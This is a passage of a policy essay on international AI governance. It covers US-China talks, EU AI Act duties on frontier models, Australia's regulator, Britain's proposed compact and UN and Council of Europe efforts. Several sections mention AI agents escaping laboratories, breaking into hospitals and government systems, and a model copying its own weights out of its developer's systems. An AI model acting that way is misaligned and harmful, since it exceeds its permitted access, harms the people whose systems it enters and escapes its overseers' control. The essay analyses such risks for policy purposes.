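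Chinese officials have the same fear. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and it has military AI projects that it would not want to show to Chinese inspectors. Distrust on both sides is a reason to begin with commitments that either side could break without doing the other much harm, rather than to reject every agreement.

### Disagreement about what "safe" means

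In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare, 2025), McBride and Thierer argued that American leadership would do more for AI safety than any treaty. They supported dialogue but thought binding constraints were foolish. People within one country can't agree on what a "safe" or "fair" model looks like, they wrote, so countries with different political systems have little chance of agreeing. A treaty might also press the United States to give up protections for free speech. Checking compliance would require deep access to companies' models, data and code, which companies had been reluctant to give even to the first AI safety institutes. McBride and Thierer also predicted that authoritarian states would ignore the limits and that the United States would fall behind by respecting them.

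The argument about values is much weaker against the kind of agreement that American and Chinese officials might actually negotiate than against a treaty on fairness or democracy, where it is convincing. Officials can agree that an AI agent shouldn't break into a hospital's computers without agreeing on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

The argument about leadership has weakened since January 2025, when McBride and Thierer cited research that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Nearly all of the break-ins of 2026 began at American companies, so an American lead makes the world safer only if those companies are careful. The objection about access is still serious, since no company has yet opened its models to a rival government's inspectors.

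### The leader and the follower

Governments may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. An agreement that would benefit both countries can still fail if one of them thinks the other would gain more.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead when the two countries agree to pause. Two possible rules would each treat them equally in some sense, but each would put one country at a disadvantage. If both stop on the same day, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts. If both stop at the level of the best American model, Chinese developers can continue for another six months and catch up.

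Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. These opposing accounts may both sound right because China could welcome a common ceiling but refuse a common stopping date. However, the claim about second place is an American reading of China's interests, not a published position of the Chinese government.

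A temporary deal could avoid part of this problem, because second place for 18 months is easier to accept than second place for good. Governments could also reduce the advantage of coming first, for example by guaranteeing the second-place country access to AI's medical and economic benefits. Rules on incidents and sandboxes avoid the problem almost entirely, since they barely affect who is ahead.

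### Threatening to throttle China

Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", or tighter trade limits, to get it to accept a mutual deal. Such a threat could work by lowering the payoff China expects from racing. If American restrictions took 3 points off that payoff in the first table, China would get 5 from racing and 6 from restraint when the United States restrains its developers, and 1 from racing and 2 from restraint when it doesn't. Restraint would be better for China in both cases.

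But the United States faces no such penalty, so it would still prefer to race. China would then hold back while the United States pulled further ahead, an outcome Salib and Goldstein say China will never accept. The threat can therefore produce a lasting deal only if the United States binds itself too.

The threat must also be conditional, because China has a reason to agree only if it expects lighter limits in return. The Commerce Department issued new limits on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but these give China no reason to slow down if they will stay in place whatever it does.

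America's leverage may also be shrinking. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying there has been "a paucity of orders" while China builds its own industry. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If so, a threat to cut off rented computing power or chipmaking tools might still matter.

Thorbecke gives nearly the opposite advice. She would keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, because existential risks shouldn't become bargaining chips. Her approach is better for incident reports, because both countries already have a reason to want them and threats would only confirm China's suspicion that the United States is trying to contain it. Pacing would require China to give up something valuable, so goodwill is probably not enough, and some pressure could help.

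### Military AI

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second is much narrower. Human involvement also doesn't ensure human control, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in each decision but has little control over it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

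China has been cautious even about military promises that involve no inspections. McBride and Thierer point out that China declined to sign a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI.

Negotiators could leave military AI out of an agreement, as Wagman would. That would make the agreement easier to reach, but it would not cover any agent that escaped from a military laboratory. A duty to warn the other side, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1971 for nuclear accidents, could cover that case without inspections.

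### Chips and distillation

Each government already thinks the other is acting in bad faith. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Chinese officials see the chip controls as containment. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the September meeting left unresolved. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

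A Townhall commentator who calls himself a sceptic of broad cooperation with China proposes a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls above the floor, while the two governments would coordinate on a narrow set of cross-border risks below it. He accepts that Chinese companies cheat, distil American models and steal chips, but doesn't think this removes the shared threat.

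Minimum terms are easier for the two countries to agree on for rogue agents, which benefit neither of them, than for the spread of dangerous models, because Chinese companies also use open models to win customers. American officials might see a rule delaying the publication of dangerous model weights as a safety measure, while Chinese officials might see it as a restriction on their country's most successful AI exports.

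### Company lobbying

An opinion piece in The Washington Times claims that some American AI companies are "furiously lobbying" to keep American chips out of Chinese data centres because they fear Chinese competition. It doesn't name the companies. Nvidia, by contrast, wants to sell chips to China. Companies therefore push American policy in both directions, for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

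AI developers also cite China to explain why they can't slow down. Thorbecke thinks the strongest pressure since ChatGPT has come from competition among the companies. If so, American law could relieve much of it without China's agreement.

Salib and Goldstein note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower frontier development. These calls commit the companies to little until somebody proposes a specific limit, and a company can sincerely want a limit while hoping that it hurts a competitor more. Negotiators can still use the calls, because a government can ask for restraint more easily when its largest developers have already done so.

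### Changes of government

A new American president may abandon the promises of the previous one. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask which of these policies the next president would keep.

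A treaty would be somewhat harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties before. Xi faces no competitive election, but his government can also reverse a policy suddenly, and outsiders would have less warning.

This is a serious problem for a halt that might last decades. It matters less for pacing, because the extra year or two Amodei wants could fit within the rest of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Small commitments can also survive a change of president. Biden made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and the understanding Bessent described two years later goes further.

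Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the military understanding in writing or agree on a definition of an AI incident. Neither step would require inspectors or weaken either country's position in the AI race.

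## The European Union and other governments

The G20, the forum of large economies that meets in Miami, also includes the European Union (EU), Britain, Australia and India. These members build few or no frontier models, but rogue agents and leaked models can harm their hospitals and ministries as easily as American ones. None of them can slow the race between the United States and China, but they can set conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets, and the EU has already done so by law.

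### The EU's market and its chip machines

The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, so American developers want to sell there. Its AI Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, while the White House accord relies on voluntary commitments from American companies. European officials can therefore require some things of OpenAI that American federal officials mostly have to request.

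The EU is also home to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. A treaty that tracked chips from the factory onwards would be much easier to enforce with Dutch help. But the Dutch government, not the European Commission, decides on ASML's export licences. It has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging. The machines also contain American parts, so the US has leverage over their export too. It would be hard to leave the Netherlands out of a chip agreement, but the Dutch probably couldn't force other countries to accept one.

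### What the AI Act requires of frontier models

The AI Act requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models and their hardware from hackers, and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include loss of control, cyber offence and help with biological or chemical weapons.

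The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

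Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer must decide in advance how much of this risk is acceptable and test whether its model stays within that limit. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the developer must then send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Because each developer chooses its own limit, the AI Office has to judge the developer's reasoning, which is harder than checking a model against a fixed number.

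Under the code, every developer must plan for the theft of model weights by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a state. A model that tries to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems counts as an insider. Developers must also consider other attackers they expect, but the code doesn't explicitly require them to defend against the hacking agencies of the most capable states, as RAND's level 4 does. Models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public are exempt from these security requirements. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it covers more closed models each time a more capable open model is released.

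The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories to the code have two days after learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. The code sets these deadlines, as ALLAI says, although BCLP, a law firm, attributes them to the AI Act. For general-purpose models, the Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

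The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows which rules now apply:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
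| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Rules for many high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

A law called the Digital Omnibus introduced the delays in July 2026. They affect the rules on what businesses may do with AI in sensitive areas, but not the duties on frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the same law expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

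The AI Office has broad powers but may lack the staff to use them. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that it can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

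The duties also cover open-weight models above the threshold, though an order to withdraw one wouldn't affect the copies already downloaded. A Chinese company that gives its model away and earns almost nothing in Europe has less to lose from a fine than OpenAI does.

### An American agent in a European hospital

Suppose an American company's agent, running in the United States, breaks into a hospital in Lyon and copies unpublished files. The company finds out eight weeks later, as OpenAI did with Medicare.

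The company has five days to report a serious breach if it has signed the code and the agent runs on a model it sells in the EU. The report goes to the authorities, so somebody in Brussels or Paris would still have to warn the hospital. Another EU law gives essential services, including the hospital, 24 hours to send a first warning of a significant incident, but the hospital can't do this until it notices the break-in, and the Australian agencies never noticed theirs.

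The result is much less certain if the agent runs on an unreleased research model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only internally, provided this doesn't affect people's rights. A lawyer for the hospital could argue that an intrusion into patients' files does affect their rights. The company's lawyer could answer that this was a test that went wrong. The same uncertainty would apply to most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

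The AI Office could not switch the agent off in either case. It has no authority to enter a data centre in Texas, and its fines come months or years after the event. The threat of fines may still deter careless testing by companies that want European customers.

France could also complain to the American government. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* contends that international law arguably requires states to take care that agents on their territory don't harm people abroad. But it adds that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. After the incidents of 2026, the United States would find it harder to call the next break-in unforeseeable, but no central authority could make it pay compensation.

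### What holds the EU back

The American government opposes much of the EU's digital law. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. These disputes were mostly about taxes and social media, but a large fine on an American AI developer would probably start another, which gives the Commission a reason to enforce the AI Act gently.

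The EU also wants to depend less on American technology. When the US export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, European customers lost access to them too. President Macron of France welcomed American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity. A government that concludes it can't rely on access to American models will want European frontier models, or open ones that nobody can withdraw. A worldwide cap on training would keep Europe behind and a delay on releasing open weights would take away its fallback, but a duty to report incidents would do neither.

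EU members also disagree with each other. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral, and the other governments had to negotiate a compromise. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission could promise Washington that European companies will report escaped agents, but not that a French military laboratory will. An agreement that covered military AI would need the consent of the national governments.

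The EU isn't part of the talks between the United States and China. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might warn Washington through the new channel while European governments heard nothing.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and it may apply them everywhere if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two. Other governments sometimes then copy the rules, as Brazil did with much of the EU's data protection law.

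Some EU duties on frontier models are well suited to having effects beyond Europe. A developer that secures its model's weights against theft also protects people outside the EU, and a test that finds a dangerous ability is informative wherever the model is used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice might shape expectations worldwide. OpenAI's governance framework, which responds to both Californian and EU law, is some evidence that it has.

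Companies can easily confine other duties to Europe. OpenAI had signed the code a year before it discovered the Medicare breach, but still took 29 days to tell Australia. Companies can also sell a different product in Europe or none at all. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-handling model from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. xAI blocked Grok's sexualised images only where they were illegal.

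Not all governments are following Europe. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that favours flexible governance over new regulators for AI. China also signed, according to Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). Market pressure can probably improve how American companies test and protect the models they sell, but it is unlikely to affect Chinese open models or models kept inside a laboratory.

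### Australia after the breaches

Australia has no frontier AI developers, and it has had more reason than most countries to find out what a government in that position can do. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that the prime minister responded to the Medicare breach by stressing the need for global safeguards, although the breach had also exposed gaps in Australia's own defences.

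On 10 November 2026 he announced a national regulator. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that its standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment. If the final law keeps that wording, it could cover the research models that the EU's act largely leaves out. Companies would also have to notify the government quickly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions.

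The same day, the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, whose findings it has not published. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government should only "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, which is more cautious than the announcement.

Another recommendation addresses a gap in criminal law. Hacking offences generally require a person who intended the break-in, and it isn't clear that the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors could then focus on how the company ran its tests, without having to prove intent. The regulator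 could also penalise companies that refuse to let Australia's AI Safety Institute check their models.

The Australian government doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027, and its plans depend on companies wanting to stay in a market of about 27 million people. Most frontier companies would probably rather send a few incident reports than leave, but they might refuse to give the government access to unreleased models, which is what it would need most.

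### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has a leading testing institute and will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
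- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first two guardrails would help with rogue agents. Only the last few words address leakage, and it is unclear from the announcement whether they would restrict open weights. The Compact also has no deadlines, thresholds or means of verification so far. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, which may supply some of the detail. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, so an equally vague British proposal would be awkward.

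In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and also compares Burnham to Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The precedent is useful because Brown's 2009 summit set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators without a treaty. But Brown was responding to a collapse that every government could already see, and the American government wanted new rules.

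The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a strong text. A coalition of willing countries would avoid the veto, but the countries with the AI laboratories might not join. Britain also can't point to much AI regulation at home, because it is putting an international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Its offer to lend the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries is more immediately useful. A small country can't easily test a frontier model, and it may trust British results more than the developer's.

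### The United Nations

The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts, who assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The accompanying Global Dialogue gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss what to do about them. The panel somewhat resembles the UN's climate panel, which gave negotiators a common account of the science but couldn't make governments cut emissions.

A shared account of how dangerous AI is would help with premises 1 and 2, because governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about what to give up. The UN is poorly placed to settle premise 5, because its panel and dialogue deal only with non-military AI and neither can inspect companies or impose obligations. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's membership and the United States voted against it.

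The US government objects to more than the panel. When India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, Deccan Herald noted that the US government had already rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralised control" over AI. A treaty with an inspectorate would be that kind of control, but governments could be required to tell each other about escaped agents without a central body.

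### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Countries outside Europe may join, but China has not signed.

The convention requires its members to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people harmed by AI, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each government must apply these duties to its own public bodies. For private companies, it may apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". This concession made the treaty easier for the United States to sign.

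The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

That last condition might cover a test in which agents break into hospitals. But the treaty contains no deadline for warning another country, no standard for protecting model weights and no inspectors. It shows that dozens of countries can agree on a binding text about AI if it leaves out the armed forces and lets each government decide how to treat its companies. A treaty on frontier AI would most need to cover the armed forces and set common rules for companies.

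### A narrow deal or a wide one

The United States and China could make an agreement first and invite other governments later. Two governments can agree on a text faster than 190 can, and these two have authority over nearly all frontier developers. The FATF and the NPT also started with far fewer members than they have now.

However, the two powers would write the rules for their own benefit. Their incident channel doesn't require either of them to warn other countries, so it would not have helped Australia. They might also agree to restrict open models because both want to control who gets capable AI. Other countries would then depend on access that either power could cut off. Countries that had no part in writing such rules would have little reason to adopt them unless joining gave them access to chips or models.

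A wide agreement would give those countries a voice and leave fewer places for an agent to keep running. Bennett School (2025), at the University of Cambridge, argues that the G20 has deliberately kept AI governance separate from other rivalries, with each presidency since China's in 2016 building on the last. That is an achievement, but the subjects have been easy. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which ministers adopted in North Carolina in September, covers productivity, growth and the workforce. A text that 20 governments can all accept tends to require little of them, and the United States and China could ignore one that required a lot.

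How many countries are needed depends on what the agreement is for:

| Purpose | Smallest group that could achieve most of it |
|---|---|
| Warning the victims of an American company's agent | The United States and the victim's country |
| Limiting frontier training | The United States and China, with Taiwan and the Netherlands to help control chips |
| Delaying the publication of dangerous weights | Every country with a developer close to the frontier, above all China |
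| Removing an agent that copies itself | Every country with large data centres, and eventually nearly all countries |

The first row does not require a deal with China or a worldwide treaty. An agreement between the United States and its allies would have covered most of the incidents of 2026, but it would do nothing about Chinese open models. American officials might prefer such an agreement to a new international body.

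The United States and China would do better to negotiate limits on frontier training by themselves, but incident notification becomes more useful with each government that joins. They could therefore open their incident channel to any government that accepts the same duty to report, before they agree on anything harder.
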